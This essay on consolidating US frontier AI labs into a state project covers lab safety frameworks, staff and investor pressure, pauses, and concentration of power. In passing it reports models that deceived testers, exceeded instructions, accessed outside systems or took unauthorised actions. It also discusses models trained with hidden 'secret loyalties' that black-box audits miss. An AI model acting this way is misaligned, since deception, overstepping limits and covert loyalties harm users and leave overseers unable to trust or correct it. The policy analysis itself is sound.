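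A classified project would exclude most foreign researchers. The think tank MacroPolo found that only 37% of the top AI researchers working at American institutions in 2022 had earned their undergraduate degrees in the United States, while 38% had earned theirs in China. Many have since become citizens or could get clearances, but the project would still lose a large part of the field.

Who left would matter as much as how many. Suppose a hypothetical lab has 1,000 technical staff, 50 of whom work on alignment. If half of the alignment team and 4% of the other staff resigned over a military project, the lab would keep about 94% of its staff but only half of the people best able to notice a misaligned model. Under a civilian management that gave safety staff more authority than before, the people most eager to race might instead be the ones to leave for investor-funded work abroad.

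AI could make the loss of alignment staff easier to overlook. If METR is right that AI caused most of Anthropic's recent acceleration, a state project that took over the labs' models could lose many of its researchers and still make fast progress. Its managers might then see little reason to win back the alignment staff who had left, even as the new models it was training became harder to check.

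## Voluntary commitments and public pressure

A private lab that loses its alignment staff has some reason to win them back, because it competes for recruits and wants a good reputation. It also needs customers and investors, and its managers don't want to look more reckless than their rivals. Safety advocates use these incentives to push companies towards caution. Opponents of consolidation argue that the same pressure would have little effect on a state monopoly, which would have a budget from Congress, one main customer and no domestic rival. The argument depends on how much effect the pressure has had on private labs, and on whether voters, Congress, unions or courts could replace it.

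### How a safety framework puts pressure on a company

Anthropic published the first safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. It consisted mainly of if-then promises. If a model could help people make biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would need stricter safeguards against misuse and theft, and would pause development if it couldn't put them in place. In a review of the policy's first two and a half years, Anthropic (2026) explains that it hoped its staff would treat safeguards as a condition of launching a model and that competitors would feel pressure to make similar promises.

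Anthropic credits its Responsible Scaling Policy with making it build better filters for questions about chemical and biological weapons, and it brought in the policy's stricter safeguards in May 2025. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frameworks of their own soon after Anthropic released the policy.

Governments then tried to spread the practice. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Each promised to publish a framework by February 2025 and to decide in advance what level of risk would be intolerable. They also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below that level. Four more companies signed later.

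The signatories faced no penalty for breaking these promises. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis on the website of the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund count 12 companies with frameworks, so at least eight of the 20 signatories have none. xAI met the February deadline with a draft and promised a final version within three months, but took six.

### What the companies loosened

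Companies that did have frameworks or reporting promises also missed or weakened some of them in 2025 and 2026.

| Date | Company | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Google | Made Gemini 2.5 Pro available about three weeks before publishing a safety report on it |
| April 2025 | OpenAI | Reserved the right to relax safeguards if a rival released a dangerous model without similar ones |
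| May 2025 | Anthropic | Excluded sophisticated insiders from the thieves its new security rules had to stop, shortly before the rules took effect |
| February 2026 | Anthropic | Dropped its promise to pause |
| July 2026 | Anthropic | Narrowed its threshold for AI-accelerated research |
| August 2026 | OpenAI | Announced that it was rewriting its framework |

Sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments. Google said it had kept them, and nothing further happened.

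The end of Anthropic's promise to pause matters most. The company explained that its tests often couldn't show whether a model had crossed a threshold, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. It also thought one company might be unable to provide the strictest safeguards alone. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, had concluded that nobody could yet protect model weights from the most capable attackers. Williams and Freund report that Anthropic also ended the promise because the old policy discouraged honesty. If the company admitted that a model had crossed a threshold, it would have to pay for expensive safeguards or stop work.

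The old promise was weaker than many people thought. A footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors lacked similar ones, and the company widened that exception in the promise's second version. Anthropic also kept all its existing safeguards in February. But it withdrew the promise before it had to choose between pausing and letting less careful rivals overtake it, a choice it acknowledged no lab had yet faced.

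Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) now includes promises that depend on what competitors do:

- **Anthropic has a clear lead.** It will delay its most powerful models until it has a strong argument that they won't cause a catastrophe, but only while it still believes it has a significant lead.
- **Every leading competitor can make such an argument.** Anthropic will delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs.
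- **A competitor has a better safeguard that costs no more.** Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

None of these covers a close race against a careless competitor, which is where the model by Armstrong and colleagues predicts the least safety. Like the leader in that model, Anthropic has made its precautions depend on the size of its lead. The company says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other situations, but outsiders can't hold it to that. Officials racing China could defend this policy for the same reasons.

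Anthropic also publishes safety goals and grades itself on them. One goal was to build a system that found ways around the company's weapons filters at least as well as the outsiders it pays to do so. Anthropic recorded success in its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* on 6 October 2026, almost three months early. Such goals give staff a deadline, but Anthropic chose the goal, ran the comparison and judged the result.

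The revised policy had its first serious test on 10 November, when Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated research, a doubling in the pace of progress, based on what it expected from future models. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) notes that a document dated the previous day said Anthropic's newest model had not met the threshold. The old policy had a lower threshold for automated research, and reaching it would have required Anthropic to show that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new policy only recommends that the industry as a whole show this, and commits Anthropic to security and monitoring projects and an outside review of its risk report.

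The announcement somewhat supports the argument about honesty, since Anthropic admitted to crossing a line that it could have kept calling uncertain. But five days earlier, METR had published its doubts about the company's previous position, and securities law gave Anthropic another reason to be frank.

Critics judged the February revision more harshly. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now consider any lab's safety promises worthless. Williams and Freund also disliked the revision at first, but came to prefer an honest statement of limits to a promise they had never expected Anthropic to keep.

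### Promises that are now law

Some of what AI companies once did voluntarily is now required by law. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements. In the European Union, the AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce serious risks. The EU's code of practice, which describes one way to comply, is voluntary. Meta refused to sign it in 2025 but still has to meet the Act's requirements. Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine developers of these models up to 3% of their worldwide sales.

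The Californian law lets each developer decide most of what goes in its framework. The developer can later weaken the framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days, so its promises bind it only until it decides to change them. The fines are also small, at most $1 million per violation. A 3% European fine, by comparison, would be $1.2 billion for a company with $40 billion in sales. Anthropic raised $81 billion in its November share sale, 81,000 times the Californian maximum for one violation (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

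Vague wording makes enforcement even harder. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53 by releasing a coding model without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework's wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards weren't necessary in this case.

Companies have since begun to separate their legal duties from their voluntary promises. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers the Californian and European requirements, while its older Preparedness Framework includes practices that go further. OpenAI (2026) still calls the older document the foundation of its approach. Anthropic also has a separate compliance document. Regulators will probably find these compliance documents easier to enforce than the more ambitious voluntary promises.

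Even so, the voluntary frameworks gave legislators something to copy, which may be the most lasting result of the pressure on companies. In March, Williams and Freund argued that Anthropic should campaign harder for regulation if competition really prevented it from acting alone. By June, Amodei (2026), in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, was calling for mandatory testing like that for aircraft, with the power to block or reverse a model's release.

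### Recruits, staff and investors

Few people can do frontier research, so labs care what those people think. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he claims, the other companies almost always become more interested in that practice. He is not a neutral source, but the mechanism is plausible because the industry pays so much for talent.

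On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face hack, employees of the leading labs tried a more public approach and published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". More than 1,200 people signed it, including senior executives (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development" (MLex, 2026, *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development*).

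OpenAI endorsed the letter and accepted, in a statement that Mowshowitz quotes in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, that the world might at some point need to control the pace of AI. Within seven weeks, Amodei had published his September essay and other chief executives had supported it. The letter probably made it easier for them to speak, although the hack had also alarmed Altman.

But the signatories made no demands of their own employers, such as a pause, and didn't threaten to resign. The likely reason, as the title of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) suggests, is that each lab would lose by slowing down alone. Supporters of consolidation can fairly cite the letter, since 1,200 insiders asked the government for help with something their companies couldn't do separately. Still, the signatories asked for ways to slow AI down, not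 for public ownership.

Staff had less success when they opposed a valuable contract. Nearly 1,000 Google and OpenAI employees signed a letter urging their companies to resist the military demands that Anthropic had refused, according to TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter*. OpenAI agreed to supply the Department of War anyway.

They did better against a product that mattered less to the business. In March 2026 OpenAI indefinitely halted a planned erotic chatbot, as Newser's *OpenAI Drops Plan to Release Erotic Chatbot* (2026) reports. Employees had worried that users would become emotionally dependent and that minors would see explicit material. Investors had asked why the company would risk its reputation for so little profit, according to AI Productivity's *OpenAI Shelves ChatGPT 'Adult Mode' Indefinitely Ahead of Potential IPO*. They may be much less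 cautious about a dangerous model that is expected to earn billions.

### Whether caution has cost much

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to launch in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model had shown high levels of deception. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that the model had also gone beyond what testers asked it to do without checking with them. OpenAI confirmed the decision only after *The Wall Street Journal* had reported it.

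A lab therefore gave up a finished model over behavior close to what safety advocates fear most. OpenAI probably lost little by doing so, though. It had launched GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and two more models the week before, as Gangwar (2026) notes in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*. It then released GPT-6.2 Astra in November. An assistant that deceives its users and exceeds its instructions is also a bad product. The case doesn't show what OpenAI would do with a model that deceived people only rarely and sold very well.

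OpenAI had also slowed down in August. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), the company paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a method that trains a model by rewarding good results, after an unreleased model got into outside systems during a test. About two weeks later it released GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes this as the company's first model to reach "critical", the top level of cyber capability in its framework. OpenAI had strengthened the model's safeguards, but it was interpreting a framework it had already decided to rewrite.

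Anthropic paused the training of unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions, as Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*. It moved around 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. They couldn't return to their old jobs until their teams met the required security standards, according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026).

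On 30 November Anthropic announced that it would delay training its next model by at least six weeks. Amodei said no particular incident had led to the decision. The model will now arrive in January, and more than 100 employees are moving to safety work, according to *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei called the delay "very substantial", but in September he had wanted an extra year or two for alignment research, and six weeks is about a ninth of one year.

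Anthropic had been a public company for only 11 days when it paused the release of its next AI model, and its new shareholders could have responded by selling. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the share price rose instead. Investors may have valued the caution or thought that a six-week delay would do little harm. A pause doesn't always lower a company's share price, and fear of investors is a poor excuse for refusing a short one.

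No company appears to have given up a large part of its business to keep a promise in its safety framework. Anthropic took the most expensive stand so far when it refused the Department of War's terms, but it did so to defend limits in a contract rather than a promise in its framework.

### Competing to look safe

Rivals can also make each other more careful by pointing out failures. When xAI released its Grok 4 model in July 2025 without a safety report, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticised it publicly. xAI published a report about six weeks later. The criticism may have helped, but the EU's rules for such models had also taken effect in the meantime.

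In 2026 the two leading labs competed over which was handling the danger more responsibly. In June Anthropic said the world should have the option of slowing or pausing AI, while OpenAI argued that no single company should decide the pace, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In August they seemed to switch positions. OpenAI paused parts of its work on Astra, possibly the first time a frontier lab had publicly slowed a model over cyber risks, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026). Anthropic then said it wouldn't need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in a 186-page report, as Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) recounts. By early September Anthropic had disclosed a pause of its own. It paused because of the July incidents, but OpenAI's announcement gave it a good reason to make the pause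 public.

This competition rewards what outsiders can see, so a public pause or a long report improves a company's image while good alignment research may go unnoticed. According to PBS News, experts including former government evaluators told the Associated Press that both companies appeared to be seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own oversight.

Companies also copy each other when they weaken their safety commitments. By the end of 2025 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had all made some of their safeguards depend on what competitors did. Williams and Freund worry that other companies will use Anthropic's latest revision as an excuse to weaken their own promises without publishing more in return.

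### When a government changes its mind

A government can drop its own commitments faster than any of these companies did. In October 2023, President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, which used the Defense Production Act to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations, how they protected the weights and what their safety tests had found. President Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, hours after taking office. Three days later, he told agencies to review their actions under it and undo any that conflicted with his own policy.

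The order lasted less than 15 months, while Anthropic's promise to pause lasted 29. When Anthropic ended the promise, it published its reasons, kept its existing safeguards and listed the changes. Its board had to approve the changes after consulting the trust that helps to oversee the company, whereas Trump could revoke the order with only his signature. Companies kept their own frameworks after the revocation, so the voluntary promises briefly served as a backup for the government's rules. If a single state project had been building every frontier model under rules based on the order, one decision could have removed the safeguards from all of them.

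Some of the government's work survived, including the Commerce Department's AI safety institute, which continued as CAISI. The revocation was also democratic, because the Republican platform had promised it before the 2024 election. Voters have more power over a government than customers have over OpenAI, but they can use that power to remove safeguards as well as to demand them.

Trump's June 2026 order on voluntary pre-release reviews told agencies to use a classified process to decide which models it covered (Internet Governance Project, 2026). Anthropic has changed its thresholds several times, but anyone can read and compare the old and new versions, which outsiders can't do with a classified threshold.

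### Pressure on a state employer

Employees of a state project would have less freedom to organise than the people who signed "Pacing the Frontier". It is a crime for federal workers to strike, and President Reagan dismissed more than 11,000 air traffic controllers for doing so in 1981. In March 2025, President Trump used a national-security exception to end collective bargaining at most of the Defense and Energy departments, the two most likely to run a state AI project. If a private contractor ran the laboratory, its staff could still form a union and strike.

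Signing a letter can also be risky. In the summer of 2025, hundreds of Environmental Protection Agency employees signed a public letter protesting their leaders' treatment of science. The agency put about 140 of them on leave and later dismissed several. The director of the National Institutes of Health, by contrast, met some of the staff who had signed a similar letter. OpenAI endorsed its employees' letter, but a government that had merged the labs to win a race would be unlikely to do the same.

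Congress and elections could achieve much more than a staff letter because either could stop a project altogether, but they are slow and imprecise. A voter who dislikes how a state lab tests its models must weigh that against taxes, wars and everything else a candidate stands for. Under state control, courts could enforce a safety promise only if Congress or a regulation had made it binding, so much would depend on whether Congress wrote the framework into law.

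### How much each arrangement would lose

A passive public shareholding, test case (a), would leave nearly all of this pressure in place. The labs would still compete for recruits and customers, and rivals would still be ready to criticise them. In case (b), public directors with a voting stake would replace some of the influence of private investors. Advocates might gain from this, because they could lobby a commission whose directors may put safety ahead of profit.

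The civilian laboratory, case (c), would lose rivals and customers if it absorbed every frontier lab, though it would still have to attract researchers. Congress could make up for this by putting thresholds, mandatory pauses and staff protections into the founding law. That would be stronger than any promise a company has kept so far, and a president couldn't revoke it alone. If the same rules were only in an executive order, the laboratory would be less reliable than the companies it replaced.

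A classified project, case (d), would lose almost all of these checks. It would have no customers who could object and no public framework to compare with its conduct, and its staff couldn't explain their concerns in an open letter. How much that matters depends on what an advocate thinks safety requires. The pressure on private labs has produced published thresholds, better filters, one shelved model and several pauses of a few weeks. An advocate who thinks alignment needs years of extra time would lose little, because such pressure was unlikely to provide it. The loss is larger for someone who expects safety to come from many small corrections, such as withholding a model that has begun to deceive its testers.

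## One project and the concentration of power

Staff letters, lawsuits and inspections work only if someone outside a lab is strong enough to make its managers listen. Davidson and Hadshar fear that a merged project would be too powerful for any outsider to do this. This is their main reason for tentatively concluding that merging the American labs would probably do more harm than good.

### How a merger would concentrate power

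A merged project would have the chips, staff and money of every lab that joined it, and no American rival. Today, if researchers at OpenAI suspect that Google has trained a model to favour Google, they have the skill to test the model, and their employer has a commercial reason to publish the result. After a merger, most people with that skill would work for the project, and to report a similar problem they would have to accuse their own managers.

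The project would also have less reason to share its best AI. A company that keeps a strong model to itself loses customers to any rival that sells one nearly as good, so competition pushes labs to sell better products sooner, to more people and at lower prices. Companies still hold models back, for three to nine months by Kokotajlo's guess, but a lab that waits much longer risks losing its market. A monopoly can wait longer because its customers have no rival to switch to. If the project's own officials used models two years ahead of anything on sale, a newspaper investigating the project or a state government fighting it in court would have much weaker AI than the officials it was trying to check.

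Finally, a merger would tie AI development more closely to the White House. Because the president has limited time, Davidson and Hadshar expect the government to be more deeply involved in one project than it could be in several. The project could use state powers that no company has, and the project and the government would each become less able to resist the other.

### Coups and hidden loyalties

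People who try to seize power illegally have always needed many others to cooperate. In December 2024, President Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea declared martial law and sent troops to the National Assembly. Citizens blocked the troops, many soldiers and police carried out their orders half-heartedly, and lawmakers voted to end martial law within hours. An AI system doing the work of soldiers and officials would fully carry out such orders unless its developers had trained it not to. Bostrom (2025) warns in *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* that AGI could automate intelligence analysis, propaganda, policing and much of what armed forces do, which would make coups easier.

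If several labs have comparable models, someone planning a coup with one lab's model has to worry about opponents who use the others. With a single project, the plotters might be the only people in the country with the most advanced systems.

They might not even need to give the systems openly illegal orders if the models had secret loyalties, meaning that someone had trained them to covertly advance a particular person's interests while otherwise behaving normally. Such a model might manage military supplies reliably for years, then delay deliveries to units that opposed that person during a disputed election. Davidson and Hadshar think a single project could probably install a secret loyalty undetected more easily, because fewer independent experts could expose it.

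How much those experts could do depends on what they can inspect. In *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, Lamerton and Roger (2026) planted a loyalty in several small models. Testers who could only query the models mostly missed it, but checks of the training data found it. Rival companies can usually only query each other's models, so competition alone might not reveal a secret loyalty. Inspectors with access to the training data would have a much better chance, whoever owned the lab. Competition would still help because some experts would not work for the suspected lab, and a regulator or court could hire them.

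Having several labs means more executives might be tempted to plant a hidden loyalty in a model, but each could corrupt only one company's models. A government that used models from three companies could have two check the work of the third. If every ministry and military command relied on one family of models, a single hidden loyalty could affect them all.

### How sure Davidson and Hadshar are

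Davidson and Hadshar say it is very unclear whether centralization would be good or bad, and that no one should be very confident it would be good. They lean against it because they expect a merger to reduce the risk of misalignment only slightly while greatly increasing the risk of dictatorship. They also think that even without a coup, a single project would give fewer people a say in the future.

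Their conclusion depends on how likely they think each danger is. They put the risk of catastrophe from misalignment below 10%, which they say is lower than many people's estimates. An advocate who put it at 50% and thought a merger would halve it could accept everything they say about power and still favour the merger. They also think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement is much larger than the difference between one project and several, so they would rather improve whichever arrangement emerges than campaign over the number of projects.

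### Bostrom's alternative

Bostrom, who helped develop the race model, has worked out an alternative to a state project in some detail. In his "open global investment" model, one or more companies develop AGI, people and governments around the world can buy shares in them, and the host government sets the safety rules. Bostrom says the present system roughly fits this description, and that people who like the model should resist nationalization, which would move the world further from it.

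The host government would promise not to seize the companies, tax them punitively or force foreigners to sell their shares. To make this promise more credible, a company could put some of its data centres abroad. Foreign governments could also hold digital keys that let them jointly shut down the American data centres if Washington broke the promise. Bostrom also expects wide ownership to protect the companies, because influential people who own shares in a lab will oppose a seizure. A foreign rival that shares in the profits might be a little less eager to race or to sabotage the work.

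The main protection against abuse of power is that the company can decline to build or release a system and the government can forbid it. Bostrom calls this a dual veto in a LessWrong discussion of the paper. In a state project, only the government decides.

A company's veto is a weaker check on the government when the government can turn to another company. Suppose, for illustration, that the government would approve a certain dangerous use of AI 30% of the time, and so would each company. If there is only one company and it decides independently of the government, both approve 9% of the time. If there are five companies, all deciding independently, and the government needs only one of them, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%. The use then goes ahead about 25% of the time, only slightly less than if the government decided alone. The Department of War was in a similar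 position when it turned from Anthropic to OpenAI. Companies' decisions also aren't independent of the government's if officials can punish a company for refusing.

The company's veto is therefore strongest when there is only one company. Bostrom notes that competition weakens any single company's power to hold back, but he takes no position on whether one company or several would be better. In his one-company version, the government could restrict rivals' access to chips and let the favoured company buy those rivals. Investors would own the resulting monopoly, but most of what Davidson and Hadshar say about lost rivals and restricted access would still apply. *Open Global Investment* (Algon, 2025), a summary of the debate, rates the concentration of power as "low" under the one-company version and "high" under a Manhattan-style project. The "low" rating seems too generous if the company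 is the only one in the world with AGI.

### Who would own it

Supporters of public ownership usually assume that it would be fairer than private ownership. Bostrom questions this because only about 4.2% of the world's people live in the United States, and an American state project would leave the other 95.8% with no share and no vote.

He compares the two arrangements using the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality. To calculate it, line people up from the smallest owner to the largest and plot what fraction of the total they own between them as each person is added to the line. If everyone owns the same amount, the plot is a straight diagonal. The more unequal the ownership, the further the curve sags below the diagonal. If B is the area under the curve, then:

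**Gini = 1 − 2B**

This gives 0 for perfect equality and almost 1 if one person owns everything.

If all Americans owned a project equally, the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the 95.8% of the world's people who own none of it, then rise in a straight line to 100%. The area under the curve would be ½ × 0.042 = 0.021, so the Gini coefficient would be 1 − 2 × 0.021, or about 0.96. Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for the world's share ownership, so ownership through global investment would be less unequal. He adds that governments would tax the companies' profits and spend some of the money on people who own no shares.

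The ranking reverses if inequality is measured by the share held by the top 1%. In the equally owned American project, the top 1% of the world's people would hold at most about 24% of the total (1 ÷ 4.2). The richest 1% already own almost half of the world's wealth, and Bostrom thinks share ownership is even more concentrated. Global investment does better on the Gini coefficient because that measure includes hundreds of millions of moderately wealthy people outside the United States and gives little weight to how much the very richest own. An American voter might also object to counting the whole world. Among Americans alone, the equally owned project would have a Gini coefficient of 0, while the richest 1% of Americans own 54% of the country's publicly traded shares.

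The comparison also assumes that ownership of AI labs is spread roughly like share ownership in general. But founders and early investors own much of these companies, and they often keep extra votes. In Bostrom's own illustration, one class of share carries 1,000 votes. If a company had one million of these shares and 999 million ordinary ones, the holders of 0.1% of its shares would have a majority of the votes.

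Above all, the 0.96 figure measures ownership rather than control, which is what matters in a coup. It would be the same whether the president obeyed the courts or ignored them. Bostrom concedes that it is optimistic to assume every American would have equal influence. He also points out that shareholders, like voters, mostly leave decisions to others, and that three fund managers control about a quarter of the votes in America's largest companies.

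### Nobody elected the companies

The obvious reply to Davidson and Hadshar is that power over AI is already concentrated. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Konwinski (2026) takes the danger of AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons seriously, but complains that a handful of private companies are starting to decide who can work at the frontier. The public can't vote out the founders of companies such as Anthropic.

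Critics on LessWrong made related complaints about Bostrom's model. One pointed out that insiders can steer a company's AI for their own benefit, even against other shareholders, and that the builders of a superintelligence might do the same. Bostrom answered that officials also misuse their positions, and that the choice may depend mainly on how much one trusts the particular people likely to run the companies or the government project. That is fair, but it makes the case against a government project depend partly on who holds office.

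Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI risk, objected that the model would make founders and early investors enormously rich for work that had endangered everyone. According to Algon, Bostrom replied that it might be wrong to punish people retroactively for following the incentives society gave them, but that he would accept higher taxes on extreme gains if the taxes stayed well short of confiscation.

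A better answer to the complaint about unelected executives is that keeping control of AGI separate from control of the state protects the public even if neither the labs nor the government is especially trustworthy. A chief executive who wanted to take over the country would have to defeat or deceive a government that has courts, police and an army, whereas a president with sole control of AGI would already have the police and the army.

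The separation might not last if one company pulled far ahead. A lab whose AI speeds up its own research could get so far ahead that nobody, including the government, could resist it. METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has roughly doubled in speed, mostly because of AI, makes this possibility harder to dismiss than in 2024, when Davidson and Hadshar were already very concerned about it and suggested several remedies. The government could closely supervise how the leading company trains and uses its AI, and require it to sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best. It could also make the company sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best one. Davidson and Hadshar think measures like these could make the risk very low if governments carried them out well, though forced sales would also give thieves more places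 to steal weights from.

### Checks that a government can repeal

Supporters of a state project can offer remedies. Davidson and Hadshar describe a project that would only train and safety-test the basic models, while many companies would adapt and compete to sell them. Congress could also forbid the project to lobby, buy advertising or invest in the media. Under such rules the public would keep its access to advanced AI, and the project would have fewer ways to influence politics.

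They object that these checks would be a matter of policy. A company has to share its products to stay in business, but a state project would share them because the law required it, and the people running the government could change the law. Davidson and Hadshar say they have seen no plan robust enough to stop a very powerful project from ignoring its checks. Choosing trustworthy leaders wouldn't be enough, because people who no longer depend on customers, voters or colleagues hear less criticism, and a job with that much power attracts people who want power.

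The most detailed attempt at an answer, Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), gives some of the checks to other countries. It describes a project with nine founding members, including the United States, Britain, Japan and the Netherlands. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to settle ordinary questions alone. Major decisions, such as what values to train into the models and when to deploy them, would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders. The leaders of every founding country would have access to switches that could turn off the data centres. If the technology allowed, each founder would also hold part of the encrypted model weights, and six of the nine would have to agree to unlock them.

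Congress couldn't remove a switch in Tokyo by changing American law. But half of the data centres would be on American soil, and a model's weights have to be unlocked for it to run, so American officials might find a way to copy them. The United States has also broken such a partnership before. Roosevelt and Churchill agreed in 1943 and 1944 to share atomic research, including after the war. Once the bomb worked, as Bostrom recounts, Congress cut Britain off with the McMahon Act of 1946, and Britain had no similar switch to shut down the American programme. The international project would be safer than a purely American one, but Forethought still lists the concentration of power among its main worries when comparing the plan with well-regulated private companies.

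Opponents of consolidation have to apply the same test to their own alternative. Safety rules for companies are also policy that a new president can reverse, as Trump did when he revoked Biden's reporting rules within hours of taking office. The remedies for a runaway company would be just as easy to repeal. Even the separation between labs depends partly on competition law, which a government friendly to the labs could choose not to enforce.

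Bostrom argues that property rights are firmer, because the Constitution protects them and even foreign shareholders can sue if the government takes their property. But the government can seize a company if it pays the owners, so the Constitution protects their money better than their veto. And the export order on Anthropic's models did not involve a seizure.

Both arrangements rely on rules that politicians can reverse, but the consequences of a reversal would differ. If Congress repealed the safety rules for companies, the country would return to a private race, with its danger of accidents, but several labs would still have their own staff, chips and models, and a later Congress could regulate them again. If a president threw off the checks on a single project, there would be no other lab to turn to, and creating one would take years and the cooperation of the same government. This is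 the strongest part of the argument about power, but the chance to reverse a mistake doesn't help against an accident that kills everyone, which no later Congress could correct.

### The four test cases

The argument hardly applies to test case (a), passive public shareholding, because the labs would remain rivals. Bostrom also welcomes government funds as investors. The main concern is that the state's shares might be worth more if one lab became a monopoly, which would give officials a reason to be lenient on mergers.

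If the public held a voting stake in the labs, as in case (b), the labs would still compete. But a president who controlled the commission that voted the public's shares could influence all the companies at once, so the rules for appointing and dismissing commissioners would matter a great deal. Bostrom regards a government's golden share as a form of soft nationalization that fits his model less well than ordinary ownership does.

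If a public civilian laboratory, case (c), absorbed every frontier lab, it would remove all the rivals, and its openness would be only as secure as the law that required it. If it worked alongside the companies instead, it would add another group of independent experts. Konwinski favours something close to this, a research commons with enough resources to compete. Safety advocates who fear concentrated power have good reason to support a laboratory of this second kind, even if they oppose a merger.

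The argument is strongest against the classified project, case (d). Officials would control the only frontier models and could keep the best ones from the public. Only people with a security clearance could read the training data, and the government could revoke that clearance. If someone planted a hidden loyalty in a model, the people best placed to find it would depend for their access on the officials who might be responsible.

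## Whether opposition is the right response

Suppose consolidation would be worse than a realistic alternative. Safety advocates might still be wrong to oppose it, just as a town that can't stop a motorway may do better to negotiate over the route. An opponent needs three further premises:

1. Advocates can make consolidation less likely.
2. Opposition doesn't cost them more than it gains.
3. They couldn't do more good by helping to shape a state project.

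### Whether a takeover is inevitable

The first premise fails if the government will take over the labs regardless of what advocates do. Aschenbrenner came close to saying this in 2024, when he argued that no government would leave AGI to start-ups.

Others expect officials to expand their control gradually, taking each new power in response to a particular security scare. Officials might put inspectors inside the labs, then restrict who can buy the best models, then limit what researchers may publish, and perhaps acquire some shares. They would merge the labs only as a last resort, because a merger would mean separating AI research from companies such as Google and fighting their shareholders in court. Officials mainly want to control cyberweapons and keep technology from China, and they can do much of that without owning the labs.

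The events of 2026 mostly fit the gradual forecast. The Department of War, the Commerce Department and the White House each gained some control over a lab without buying a share. Trump then told *TIME* that the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic (Stan, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*, 2026). But about two weeks earlier he had rejected calls for greater oversight of AI (PBS News, *Trump pushes back as AI leaders fuel calls*, 2026), so his interest in shares is weak evidence that he wants control over what the labs do.

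Davidson and Hadshar think a merger is plausible but not inevitable. In an appendix to their Forethought piece, they answer three counterarguments.

- **Cost.** Training may become so expensive that only one project can afford it. They reply that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to develop, two projects can share the revenue and both cover their costs. With development costs of $200 billion and total revenue of $500 billion, each of two equal projects would earn $250 billion. Competition law also discourages monopolies.
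- **A runaway lead.** One lab might get too far ahead to catch, but they think close supervision and forced sales could prevent this.
- **National security.** The government will want to be heavily involved, but it can do this through defence contracts and partnerships with several companies.

When they discuss cost, opponents of consolidation acknowledge that there may eventually be only two or three labs, which would be easier to merge than six. They also accept that if a merger were certain, safety advocates should start working early on a good version of it.

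Other military technologies give another reason to doubt that a merger is inevitable. Private firms make most of the steel, electricity, computers and jet engines that armies depend on. The government keeps only the last steps secret, such as the design of a particular bomber. Nuclear weapons are unusual because the state oversees most of their production.

AI resembles electricity if an army has to do a lot of its own work to make a model useful as a weapon. That was a reasonable description in 2024 but is less accurate now. In his June essay, Amodei argues that the hacking abilities of Claude Mythos Preview proved that AI models are tools of national strategic consequence. Even so, when the government became alarmed about the later Mythos 5, it restricted access for 18 days rather than seizing Anthropic.

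More government control over the labs looks very likely, but a merger remains uncertain. Advocates who oppose all government control will probably lose, but those who oppose only a merger might affect the result. Public opinion may not help them, since Verasight polling found that 69% of Americans supported taking half of the AI companies' stock for the public. Advocates may have more influence through the labs' researchers, whom any merged project would need. In a crisis, though, a president could act by order within days, leaving advocates little time to organise.

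### Weighing opposition against influence

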